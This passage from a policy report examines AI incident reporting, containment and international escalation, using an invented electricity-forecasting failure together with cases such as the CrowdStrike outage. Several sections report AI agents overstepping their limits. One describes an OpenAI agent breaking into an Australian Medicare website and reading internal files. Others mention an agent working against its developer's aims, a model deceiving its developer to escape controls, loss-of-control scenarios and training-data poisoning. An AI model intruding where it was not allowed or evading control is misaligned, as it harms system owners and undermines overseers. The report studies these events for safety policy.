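At 14:00 on the first day, the vendors' customer lists together include all 20 operators. If the vendors sent those lists to one authority, it could see the full extent of the failure five hours after it began. No rule in the table requires them to. A report from the provider would be less useful, because the provider could name the three vendors but perhaps not their customers.

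Under the laws alone, no authority would learn that all 20 operators were affected. NIS2 covers the 12 in France, Germany and Poland. It defines a significant incident as one that has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption or considerable damage. A cautious operator might well report a 6% error in its forecasts, but others could decide not to because their reserves had covered it. At most, three national authorities would receive four early warnings each. Authorities are supposed to inform each other when an incident affects several EU countries, so one of them might connect all 12 warnings on the second or third day.

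The British operators report under separate national rules, which mainly concern the continuity of essential services. The American operators must tell the Department of Energy about serious disturbances such as emergency cuts in supply, but their customers did not lose power. Even the future rule under CIRCIA would probably not apply, because the National Law Review describes it as covering events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", and the provider was entitled to install its update.

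The laws on AI models would not require a report either. The disruption was neither serious nor irreversible, so it doesn't meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, and nobody was hurt, so SB 53 doesn't apply. Article 73 of the AI Act might not cover the forecasting software even after December 2027, because the Act counts AI in electricity supply as high-risk only if it is a safety component.

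But if all 12 EU operators did report the event, each would file an early warning, a notification and a final report, making 36 documents about one fault. In the early warning, an operator only has to say whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the event could affect other countries, and it can't judge the second reliably if it has seen only its own forecasts. Only the final report has to give the likely cause, so an authority that relied on the required contents alone might wait a month to learn that the 12 incidents had the same cause.

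The provider could cut much of the duplication by giving the incident a number and asking everyone to quote it. An authority could then group 36 documents in minutes, even if the operators described the symptoms differently. Software companies already use shared identifiers for security flaws.

### How reporting rules hide shared failures

The rules miss the forecasting case partly because many of them apply only after harm has happened. Gomez and colleagues found this pattern in both the AI Act and SB 53. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm. The researchers identify one exception, for a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. Requiring harm keeps trivial reports away from the authorities, but a provider can't tell whether it has to report if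 it can't see the damage.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that three events should always trigger a report, as smallpox does under the World Health Organization's rules: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. A faulty update is not on the list. Their framework would have to catch it in a later step, which is to assess whether a near miss has revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries. The forecasting case would probably lead to an "alert", meaning governments share information without coordinating a response.

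Rules also hide shared failures when authorities assess each organisation's incident separately. Under DORA, a bank passes one of the thresholds for a major incident if more than 10% of its clients, or more than 100,000, are affected. Suppose a faulty model affects 40,000 of the million clients at each of 20 banks. No bank passes either limit, although 800,000 clients are affected in total, and DORA's rule on repeated incidents can't be used to combine the banks' cases.

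The AI Act does address harm across borders in one category, the widespread infringement. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the Act's definition, which covers acts that damage the collective interests of individuals. The same company's conduct in at least three EU countries at once can qualify, and the forecasting case affects exactly three. But the conduct must also break EU law, and an honest mistake in an update may not. In that case, the Act's two-day deadline for widespread infringements would not apply, even if the failure affected just as many countries.

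Other thresholds are hard to measure in time. The AI Act's criteria include infringement of fundamental rights, which a provider can't easily detect if it sees only its model's outputs. An operator may not know within two days whether a disruption is irreversible. SB 53 sets clear numbers for catastrophic risk, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or damage above $1 billion, but few failures would reach them. Gomez and colleagues prefer DORA's approach, which uses several moderate thresholds that firms can measure, including a duration of more than 24 hours and effects in two or more EU countries.

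A model that is slightly wrong for months is also hard to report, because no single day looks like an incident. Gomez and colleagues propose that organisations agree on a normal rate of harm and report unusual changes in it. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way. For an electricity network, the measure might be the average forecast error over a week.

The evidence for their framework is limited, because they chose the ten test incidents themselves and judged at each step what the framework would have done. Five incidents led to escalation (passing the incident to a body with wider authority), two to an alert, and three to no action. Such a test can expose gaps, but it can't show how many false alarms the criteria would cause in everyday use. Their criticism of existing law needs less evidence, because anyone can check it against the law's wording.

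A trigger based on the number of customers affected would suit shared AI failures better. A vendor knows how many customers received an update, even if it knows nothing about the harm. A rule could require a short report whenever one fault degrades a service for, say, ten operators of critical infrastructure or for operators in two countries. In the forecasting case, the vendors with eight and seven customers would fall short of ten, but they would probably meet the second condition because their customers would be in more than one country.

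### Common forms for reports

Two international bodies have designed common forms for reporting incidents. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Countries can use the criteria while keeping their own laws on who must report. The Financial Stability Board's Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), also completed in 2025, covers operational incidents in finance, whether or not AI played a part. It defines the items in a report so that computers at different authorities can read them, and it lets firms add to a first report as they learn more.

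The OECD's criteria are better for describing what an AI system did and to whom, but FIRE is more suitable in the first hours, when most answers are missing or changing quickly. FIRE also fits the duties banks already have, whereas no general duty requires a hospital or electricity network to complete the OECD's form.

Neither form alone would solve the forecasting case. If the 20 operators completed identical forms and sent them to authorities in five countries, each authority would have only four. A shared form makes the reports easy to combine, but someone still has to receive them all. The form also has to require the few items that identify a common cause, such as the model's version and the provider's incident number. An operator that doesn't know the version should have to ask its vendor.

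Work on these details has started in the United States. Participants in NIST's workshop asked for common formats and consistent terms, and NIST plans to examine what AI incident reports need to include about technical evidence and context, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Compulsory or voluntary reporting

Governments disagree about how much reporting to require. Supporters of compulsion argue that reporting takes up an organisation's staff time and may harm its reputation, while most of the benefit goes to others. Opponents argue that people who fear punishment report as little as they can, and leave out the details that would help others to learn.

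Other industries have long faced the same choice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines reporting in nine US fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. It found that few systems are meant both for learning and for holding companies responsible, because the two purposes call for opposite designs. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, while agencies without the power to punish usually run those meant for learning.

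In aviation, pilots and other staff can report safety problems to a system run by the space agency NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA can keep their identities secret, and people who report receive some protection from penalties. Wei and Heim consider it the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They add that regulators may have reason to discourage reports, since a long list of incidents can make their oversight look poor.

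The new US practices include only part of this arrangement. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so they have less to fear from reporting to it. But the practices offer nothing like the aviation system's protection from penalties. The National Law Review warns that the practices don't address legal privilege, which can keep documents out of court, and that they may become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Because of these risks, a company's lawyers might advise against describing a near miss in writing.

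Wei and Heim's study can't show which system prevents more harm, because it describes how the systems work without measuring their effect on accidents. It covers only US industries with well-established reporting and leaves out security incidents in which outsiders attack an AI system. Its finding about conflicting purposes is better supported, because the conflict appears in very different industries.

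Their work on pesticides is the most relevant to shared failures. Farm workers, doctors, poison centres and laboratories each hold part of the evidence about a harmful product, so the United States has many ways to report one. Wei and Heim think AI may need a similar range of ways to report. However, more reporting systems can also scatter the evidence. Suppose an authority suspects a common cause once it has three reports about the same model, and each of the 20 operators in the forecasting case has a 30% chance of reporting, independently of the others. If all reports go to one place, the chance of at least three is 96%. If they go to separate authorities in the five countries, the chance that at least one of them receives three is 35%.

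To match the pooled system, the separate authorities would need each operator to report about 61% of the time. A law might achieve that, but pooling voluntary reports would have the same effect without one. But pooling can make up for missing reports only if enough operators take part. If each had a 10% chance of reporting, even the pooled system would reach three reports only 32% of the time.

Compulsory reports make most sense for serious harm and for faults that a vendor knows have reached many customers, since these are few and the need to warn others is urgent. Near misses are more numerous, harder to define and easy to hide, so operators are more likely to report them to a confidential system outside the regulator. The body that receives these reports can still find a common cause if it removes the name of the hospital or network but keeps the model, version and time. If it also removed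 the supplier's name to protect the supplier, it could no longer tell which reports belonged together.

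## Containing a failure that no single organisation controls

A warning helps only if the people who receive it can act on it. By 14:00 UTC in the invented forecasting case, all 20 network operators know that their forecasts may be too low, but only the provider and the vendors can repair the model. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's 2026 workshop on AI incidents raised the same difficulty, that companies further up the supply chain may control both the technical records and the means of repair.

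### Five ways to contain a failure

| Choice | Who can do it | How fast | What it can break | Signs that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt further release | Provider, or vendor for the copies it holds | Minutes | Delays any urgent fixes in the same update | New customers report the fault |
| Return to the earlier version | Provider for a hosted model, vendor for fixed copies | Minutes to hours if hosted, days for copies | Products that vendors have adapted to the new version | The error continues or comes back |
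| Withdraw access | Provider for everyone, operator for its own service | Minutes | Every use of the model, including those that worked | Copies held elsewhere keep running |
| Switch supplier | Vendor or operator | Minutes if tested beforehand, otherwise weeks | Anything that relied on the first model's habits | Slow or refused requests, unfamiliar errors |
| Use the fallback | Operator | Minutes to hours | Speed and capacity | Growing queues, mistakes by staff |

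The times are rough, since they depend on the system and on how well people have prepared.

Halting a release is the least disruptive choice, but it doesn't help customers who already have the update. If a provider sends an update to 5% of its customers every hour and notices a fault after two hours, a halt protects the other 90%. In the forecasting case, all 20 operators received the update at once, so a halt would not help any of them.

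Rolling back to the earlier version can help everyone if the rest of the system still works with it. It may not if, for example, a vendor has rewritten its instructions to the model to suit the new version. Rolling back could also reopen a security hole that the update closed. The rollback itself may also be undone. When OpenAI reversed a faulty configuration in July 2026, automated software reapplied it.

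Withdrawing access to a hosted model stops its correct answers as well as its wrong ones. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost access, although the US order behind the withdrawal concerned only foreign nationals. Narrower measures are often possible. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes switching off only a model's tools, limiting the rate of requests and having a person review the output. A bank might let a model keep drafting letters but stop it from deciding on loans.

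Responders can choose a narrow measure only if they know which outputs are wrong. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that people who can control a system but can't observe its behaviour tend to take excessive measures, up to suspending the whole system. A provider that knew only that some answers were wrong might have to withdraw the forecasting model from hospitals and banks as well.

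Someone also needs the authority to decide. In CoSAI's example, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry it out and lawyers give advice. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) recommends settling beforehand who may accept the business cost of each option. Microsoft also advises organisations to prepare decision trees for containment. Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, told NIST's workshop that customers who improvise can do more damage than the attacker, though his slides give no cases or figures to support this.

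This advice works best when the organisation that makes the decision also bears the consequences. In a shared failure, a commander at the provider can't tell how losing the model at noon would affect a particular hospital. Vendors could tell the provider in advance which customers run services that can't stop, and agree on how much notice those customers need before the provider withdraws the model.

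### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike's faulty update shows that repairing the damage can take much longer than withdrawing the update. The company released it at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). When the company's security program read the new file on a Windows computer, it tried to use memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. The Stack reports that CrowdStrike had relied on an automated check of the file's content instead of testing the update on working machines.

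CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. That was long enough for it to crash more than eight million computers, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The Stack reports over 8.5 million.

Computers that could stay online long enough received the corrected file automatically, but many crashed again before they could download it. For those, CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* offered a manual workaround in which someone had to start each machine in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file.

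CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the usual number of Windows machines were online by the evening of 24 July, almost six days after the update's release, and about 99% by 29 July. Reaching 97% took over 100 times as long as withdrawing the update.

Those percentages make the recovery look faster than it was, because they include machines that never crashed. If a quarter of all machines had crashed, for example, 3% offline would mean that 12% of the crashed ones still needed repair. The 99% figure is more reassuring, since the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

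### Stopping the cause and restoring service

When CrowdStrike withdrew the update, no more computers could receive the faulty file, but service was not fully restored until those that had already crashed were working again. A company that announces a fix may have only stopped the cause, so operators should ask whether service has also been restored.

Recovery can also lag behind the fix when nobody has to visit individual machines. Tauschek describes how Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 began in a database service. After the database returned, backlogs of work and unstable automatic health checks delayed the other services, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. During an incident on 3 September 2026, OpenAI had a fix in place after 34 minutes but took another hour and 38 minutes to declare the incident resolved.

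Repair takes longer still if the engineers' tools depend on what has failed. In October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected the internal network of Meta, Facebook's owner, and also disabled the tools staff needed to fix it. Tauschek therefore advises organisations to keep their emergency instructions and contact lists on systems that don't depend on the service that fails.

After a provider fixes a model that gave wrong answers, the organisations that used it still have to find and correct the decisions people based on those answers. Suppose a hospital used a faulty model to write 100 patient summaries an hour from 09:00 until the provider restored the earlier version at 15:30. Every new summary would be correct, but the hospital would still have 650 to recheck. The provider's status page would show normal service while the hospital rechecked them.

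### Why switching to another supplier can fail

A second supplier may not have room for everyone who needs it. Suppose three providers of equal size each use 70% of their capacity. If one fails and its customers split equally between the other two, each of those would need 105% of its capacity. The other two can absorb the load only if all three normally run at two-thirds of capacity or less. Programs that automatically retry failed requests add to the load, since a request sent three times can use up to three times the capacity.

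Engineers know this mechanism well from failures inside single companies, such as Microsoft's outage of November 2026. There is less evidence of crowding between AI providers, and its role in the outages of 3 September 2026 is unproven.

Providers can keep their service running by limiting how many requests each customer may send, but a hospital that opens an account during an emergency may get the lowest limit. Tauschek recommends keeping a contract, login details and reserved capacity with a second supplier at all times. This costs money every month and the hospital may never use it, so it makes most sense for services that can't wait.

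The substitute may also behave differently even when it works properly. Suppose the first forecasting model labels each figure with the start of the hour and the second with the end. If nobody adjusts the software, every forecast will be an hour out. On a morning when demand rises by 5% an hour, the operator's forecasts will be off by about 5%, a shared error nearly as large as the one the switch was meant to fix. Other differences, such as how a model formats its answers, how quickly it replies or which requests it refuses, can be harder to foresee. Tauschek advises testing the substitute on the organisation's real work before any incident.

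Finally, the second supplier may depend on whatever has failed. Cursor's customers could choose between Claude and Grok on 3 September, but both were down. Even models that run on separate machines may make correlated errors, so switching suppliers may not correct wrong answers even when it restores an interrupted service.

### Working without the AI system

Switching to a fallback is often the only step an operator can take without anyone else's help, but fallbacks usually lack capacity. If a nurse needs ten minutes to summarise a patient's notes by hand, a hospital that needs 100 summaries an hour must find 17 nurses. With only ten, it falls behind by 40 summaries an hour. Hospitals can reduce the load by deciding beforehand which work can wait, which a simpler program can do, and which must be done by staff immediately.

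Staff may also have lost the skill to run the fallback, or never had it. At the 2% yearly chance of a serious AI failure assumed earlier, an operator would need its fallback about once in 50 years, and most people who worked there would never use it in a real failure. A more reliable AI system makes this worse, because staff get even less practice and managers have less reason to pay for practice.

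The loss of skill is hard to notice while the system works. It shows during an incident, when people take much longer than the written plan assumes, miss steps that experienced colleagues once did from memory, or keep using the model's output because they don't trust their own judgement. A network operator could guard against this by having one shift a month prepare a forecast by hand before looking at the model's. A large difference between the two forecasts would also be an early sign that something was wrong with the model.

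Recovery can also be slow when a system has not been restarted for a long time. In February 2017, someone at Amazon Web Services entered a wrong value and removed too many servers from S3, its storage service. Recovery took more than four hours because the company had not fully restarted those large systems in years. Tauschek suggests exercises in which an organisation deliberately switches off a provider, then measures how long the change takes, how good the work is and how smoothly the organisation can switch back. An exercise that ends once the fallback is running doesn't test the return to normal service, when staff have to clear the backlog and enter handwritten records.

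### Correcting or stopping the forecasts

In the forecasting case, suppose the provider starts restoring the earlier version at 13:30 UTC. It finishes by 15:30 for the 14 operators that use its hosted model. The vendors need two days to test and install the earlier version in the six fixed copies, so the operators using those copies have to manage without it until the early afternoon of the third day.

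Meanwhile, operators can stop using the model or correct its forecasts by hand, which is easy because every forecast is 6% too low. Dividing a forecast of 9,400 megawatts by 0.94 gives the true figure of 10,000, whereas adding 6% would give 9,964.

To compare the choices, suppose each of the 16 European operators expects demand of 10,000 megawatts. The model's ordinary errors are typically 4% and the fallback's are 7%. The table gives typical errors in megawatts, measured as the square root of the average squared error. The last two columns show the 16 operators' combined error, first if their ordinary errors are independent and then if the weather makes them correlate at 0.3.

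| What the operators do | One operator | All 16, independent | All 16, correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the faulty forecasts | 720 | 9,700 | 10,300 |
| Stop the model and use the fallback | 700 | 2,800 | 6,600 |
| Correct the forecasts by hand | 400 | 1,600 | 3,800 |

An operator considering only its own network would have little reason to stop the model, since 700 is hardly better than 720. But stopping helps the 16 operators as a group a great deal, because the fallback's errors partly cancel out while the model's 6% errors add up. An operator that decides alone may therefore keep using forecasts that the group would be better off without.

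Correcting by hand gives the smallest errors here, but only because the fault has the same known size everywhere. The provider can measure that size by running both versions of the model on the same data. An operator that estimates it from a few hours of its own errors could easily get 3% or 9%. Many AI faults can't be corrected this way. If a model leaves allergies out of patients' summaries, no formula can put them back, so the hospital has to stop using the model or check every summary against the notes.

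Uncoordinated corrections can leave operators with too much power. Suppose a vendor adds a correction to its software without telling anyone, and an operator then applies its own. The forecast rises from 9,400 megawatts to 10,000 and then to about 10,640, so the operator arranges 640 megawatts too much. If the provider restores the earlier version while all 14 operators on the hosted model are still dividing by 0.94, all 14 have a surplus at once. Operators that try to sell their extra power then find their neighbours trying to sell too, and may have to pay power stations to produce less.

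One party therefore has to announce who will apply the correction and when it ends. It is safer to attach the model's version to every forecast, so that the operator's software corrects only forecasts from the faulty version. The correction then stops automatically when the earlier version is back in use, even if a message arrives late.

### The advantage of a central repair

A central supplier can sometimes repair everyone at once, which is an argument against treating shared dependence purely as a danger. In the forecasting case, one team restores 14 operators in two hours, and those operators don't have to install anything. Counting from the start of the repair, they run the faulty version for a combined 28 operator-hours, while the six operators with frozen copies run it for 288. Those six of the 20 operators account for 91% of the total.

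The PHP flaws of October 2026 show how repairs can be delayed when no one can make them centrally. Every organisation had to install the fix on its own servers, and the NSA apparently did so about 17 days after it was released. A company that hosts a model for all its customers could make such a fix for them.

CrowdStrike's failure shows that a supplier can't always repair a shared fault centrally. The company could correct the file for everyone in one step, but the correction couldn't reach computers that crashed as soon as they started. A central repair works only if the supplier has a sound version to return to, its own tools still run, and customers' systems can receive the change. The supplier of an AI model may have no sound version if the flaw has been there since training and every earlier version has it too.

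Operators can have both central repair and independence. A network operator could use the hosted model every day and keep a fixed copy of the previous version in reserve, without updating both at the same time. In the forecasting case, that copy would have given sound forecasts as soon as the warning arrived at 14:00.

### Agents with access to several organisations

An AI agent needs access rights to the systems it acts on, usually in the form of passwords or digital keys. The operator may have issued some of these, the vendor others and a cloud company the rest. Each organisation can withdraw only the access it granted. Stopping the machine the agent runs on doesn't cancel these rights, and work the agent has started on other systems may continue.

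According to ExecutiveGov, participants at NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026 warned that isolating a single machine may not stop an agent that can use several tools and connected services. NIST's report on the workshop lists three areas that need more work: containing an agent based on what it has permission to do, withdrawing its credentials, and monitoring it more closely. Conventional responders cut off part of a network, but a speaker from the company Zenity argues in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) that containing an agent has to follow its permissions.

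When several organisations have each given an agent access, the agent is not contained until the slowest of them has withdrawn it. Suppose there are five, and each has a 90% chance of withdrawing access within an hour, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is only 59%. A list of who granted which rights, with a telephone number for each, would raise that chance more than a faster way of stopping the agent's own machine.

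Withdrawing access can also do harm. Saul notes that organisations often have no inventory of the accounts that AI systems create, so they can't tell which service will stop when they cancel an account. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave records inconsistent. If the agent has paid an invoice but not yet recorded the payment, its replacement may pay again. Tauschek recommends saving an agent's progress at intervals and designing its actions so that repeating one has no further effect.

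The voluntary US practices of October 2026 advise developers to confirm containment before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. When several organisations hold the access rights, all of them have to confirm containment.

People disagree about how far existing methods apply to AI failures. Saul and the Zenity speaker told the workshop that the usual incident response cycle still applies to AI systems, with changes at particular points. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, consider a much more serious case, in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. They regard ordinary security measures as essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if the system gains significant control over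 resources before anyone notices.

The two views mostly concern different events, and neither includes a measured test of containment. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) presents its findings as participants' perspectives. NIST plans to convene a group on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, and to look for remaining gaps through exercises and real incidents. An exercise involving several organisations could at least measure how long they take to withdraw an agent's access, and record which of their services stop when they do.

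## Bringing in other governments

A government can deal with an AI failure alone if it can stop the cause, find out what happened and warn everyone at risk. If the provider in the invented forecasting case were an American company, Poland could do little more than warn its own four operators.

Each of the other governments can help. The United States has legal authority over the provider. Britain can supply forecast errors from four more operators as evidence. France can warn any of its hospitals and banks that use the same model for other work. Some governments can also lend engineers who know how to examine a model.

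Evidence from abroad can matter even if the provider cooperates fully. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado describe state-run influence campaigns that left no sign in any developer's systems. Only intelligence services and journalists detected them.

But involving other governments takes up officials' time during an emergency, and a false alarm may make those governments take the next warning less seriously. Governments therefore need a way to decide which incidents justify involving others.

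### Eight questions in order

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding whether governments should escalate an incident, issue an alert about it to share information or offer help, or discard it if it needs no international response. The longer version, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, arranges the criteria as a sequence of questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
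|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Continue | Discard |
| 2. Do the rules cover this kind of system? | Continue | Discard, though the framework itself excludes no field |
| 3. Has a model given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, have a dangerous model's weights leaked without confirmed containment, or is the developer unsure that it can still stop its system? | Escalate at once | Continue |
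| 4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | Assess them together, then continue | Assess it alone, then continue |
| 5. Has any one kind of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6. Has harm occurred in at least two countries, or is it spreading across borders and either permanent or impossible to contain without action abroad? | Escalate | Alert if it is spreading across borders in any other way; otherwise continue |
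| 7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8. Was there a near miss that could have reached level 4, caused by a weakness that other developers or countries may share? | Alert | Discard |

Responders don't need to be certain that AI was a cause. If the evidence is incomplete, they keep the incident in the process while they look for more. Similarly, a country doesn't have to confirm the cause of a disease outbreak before reporting it.

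For question 4, incidents count as related if they share a technical component, such as a model or a training dataset, and occur within about 30 days of each other. Incidents also count as related if they involve similar uses of AI within about 60 days, or the same behaviour in different companies' models within about 90 days. These windows are longer because the patterns take longer to notice. A provider can reliably spot only incidents that share a technical component by itself. To find the other two types, a central body would have to compare reports from several providers.

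For Question 7, responders judge how much of the damage is permanent. They consider whether they can halt the harm, whether the company can regain control of its system, whether engineers can restore the model and its data, and whether society can return to its earlier state. At each stage, D is the fraction of the change that nobody can reverse. If a faulty model overwrites 1,000 hospital records and staff can rebuild 800 of them from paper, D is 0.2 for the records.

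On the first morning nobody knows that figure, so responders use the worst one that fits the evidence, which might be 1. This caution follows the economists Arrow and Fisher, who argued in 1974 that when environmental damage may be permanent and its size is uncertain, there is value in keeping options open until better information arrives. Raising an alarm keeps options open because officials can withdraw it later, whereas they can't recover the days they lose by dismissing a real one.

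### How the framework performed on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues escalated five incidents in their test: AI-assisted cyber-espionage by a state, sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm from conversations with chatbots, an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence, and the poisoning of AI training data. Two others led to alerts, one about an exposed database on a platform for AI agents and the other about an agent that worked against its developer's aims. The researchers discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, a case of military targeting, and a case in which people failed to pass on a credible warning.

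Some of these results depended heavily on the researchers' judgement. The deepfakes and the psychological harm led to escalation because the researchers judged that many small harms were severe when added together. Neither incident met the severity scale's numerical thresholds for level 4 in any category. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for adding categories up, so different assessors could reasonably have stopped at level 3.

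The shorter version of the framework discarded the military case because existing laws exclude military systems. The longer version excludes no field, so the case would have gone on to question 3.

Ten incidents are also too few to show how reliable the criteria are. A framework that was wrong about one incident in four would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. None of the ten was an outage or a faulty update to a model that many organisations shared, so the test provides little evidence about the failures in the forecasting case.

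Even accurate criteria could produce mostly false alarms, because few incidents need an international response. Suppose governments assess 1,000 incidents a year, and ten need such a response. If the criteria catch nine of those ten and wrongly escalate 5% of the others, governments will face almost 60 escalations, of which only nine are justified.

### Escalation or alert in the forecasting case

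The first German and Polish operators complain at 11:30 UTC. Nobody can answer question 4 or question 6 at that point, because each complaint looks local. By 14:00 the vendors' customer lists show affected operators in five countries. All 20 operators have had to pay for reserve power, a financial loss well below level 4.

The two versions of the framework then lead to different outcomes. Under the shorter one, governments escalate only if the harm is both severe and international, so the case ends as an alert. Under the longer one, any confirmed harm in two countries is enough, so the cost of the reserve power would lead to escalation.

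An alert suits the case better because the provider will finish restoring its hosted model at 15:30, probably before five governments could arrange a meeting. The six fixed copies will stay faulty until the third day, but an alert is enough to let each government check that its own operators know about them. If reserves had run out and a city had lost power, the harm could have reached level 4, and both versions would have recommended escalation.

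Another problem with the longer version is that question 5 escalates any incident that reaches level 4, even if no other country is affected or could help. A fatal error in one hospital's own software might therefore become an international matter, although the researchers say they want international action only where a national response is insufficient. Requiring a connection to another country at that step would fix this.

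### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent was researching medical spending and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. On the Medicare site, the agent read parts of the internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

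The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The news took another nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

| What was happening | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not discovered the breach | 18 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 55 |
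| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 |
| The news was moving through the Australian government | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company reviewed its agents' past activity and found the breach. The 29-day delay after discovery was easier to avoid because OpenAI by then knew what had happened. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the delay by about 26 days, but Australia would still have waited up to 58 days in total.

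Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

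The nine days inside the government began at 2:42 am, when OpenAI emailed the wrong inbox, one meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later. Most of the nine days passed after that. The agency's security team confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the national bodies didn't hear about it for four more days. A direct line to the national cyber security coordinator could have removed most of this delay.

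Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September and called it "unacceptable", according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). A government review then made 18 recommendations, including compulsory reporting within set deadlines and a possible criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC. The government accepted all 18. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that it also plans a new AI regulator and a bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting, and acknowledged that disclosure is currently voluntary.

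Australian law can require a foreign company to report what it knows, but Australian officials can't easily check for anything the company has missed. A US authority with access to OpenAI's records might have been able to do so. A channel between the two governments would have helped before September only if someone in the US government had already known about the breach.

Taken alone, the Medicare breach would probably not justify escalation under the eight questions, because it did little damage, and only in one country. The case for escalation is stronger if responders group it with similar incidents. Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things that users had not intended. The Hugging Face attack came less than a month after the Medicare breach, so the two would fall within the 30-day window if they shared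 a technical cause. But no government could have connected them when the Hugging Face attack became public in July, because OpenAI had not yet found the Medicare breach.

### Separate responses to Grok

Governments can also respond separately to harm from the same AI system, even when they all know about it at the same time. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, while Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and the European Commission opened investigations.

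A national block could stop most people in Indonesia from using Grok, but it couldn't stop someone in another country from using Grok to alter an Indonesian woman's photograph. Only the company could change the system for everyone. The regulators also had to gather evidence about the same system several times.

Because governments acted separately, Indonesia could block Grok quickly, without waiting for Britain or the EU to agree. Governments can share evidence and tell each other about planned actions without losing that speed, as long as each still decides for itself. They need to decide jointly mainly when one country's action would interfere with another's, for example if a shutdown would cut off hospitals abroad.

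### Lessons from disease and nuclear accidents

Governments already have duties to warn each other about disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, cover outbreaks and other threats to public health. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps to run the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

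| | International Health Regulations | Nuclear notification convention |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice | Any case of a few listed diseases, such as smallpox, or an event that meets two of four tests | A release of radioactive material that has crossed a border, or may do so, and could affect safety in another country |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the country has assessed the event | "Forthwith", with no number of hours |
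| Who passes it on | A national office that WHO can reach at any time | National contact points and an IAEA centre that works around the clock |
| What the international body can do | Ask about reports from other sources, declare an emergency and make recommendations that do not bind countries | Pass on information and, if a country asks, help it |
| What it can't do | Enter a country without permission or fine it for silence | The same |

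Under the four tests in the health rules, officials consider whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They can often answer these questions before they know the cause. Under a similar rule for AI, officials could consider whether a fault affects critical infrastructure, whether its cause is unknown, whether operators abroad use the same model, and whether a government may order a shutdown. In the forecasting case, the answer to the first three questions would be yes by 14:00.

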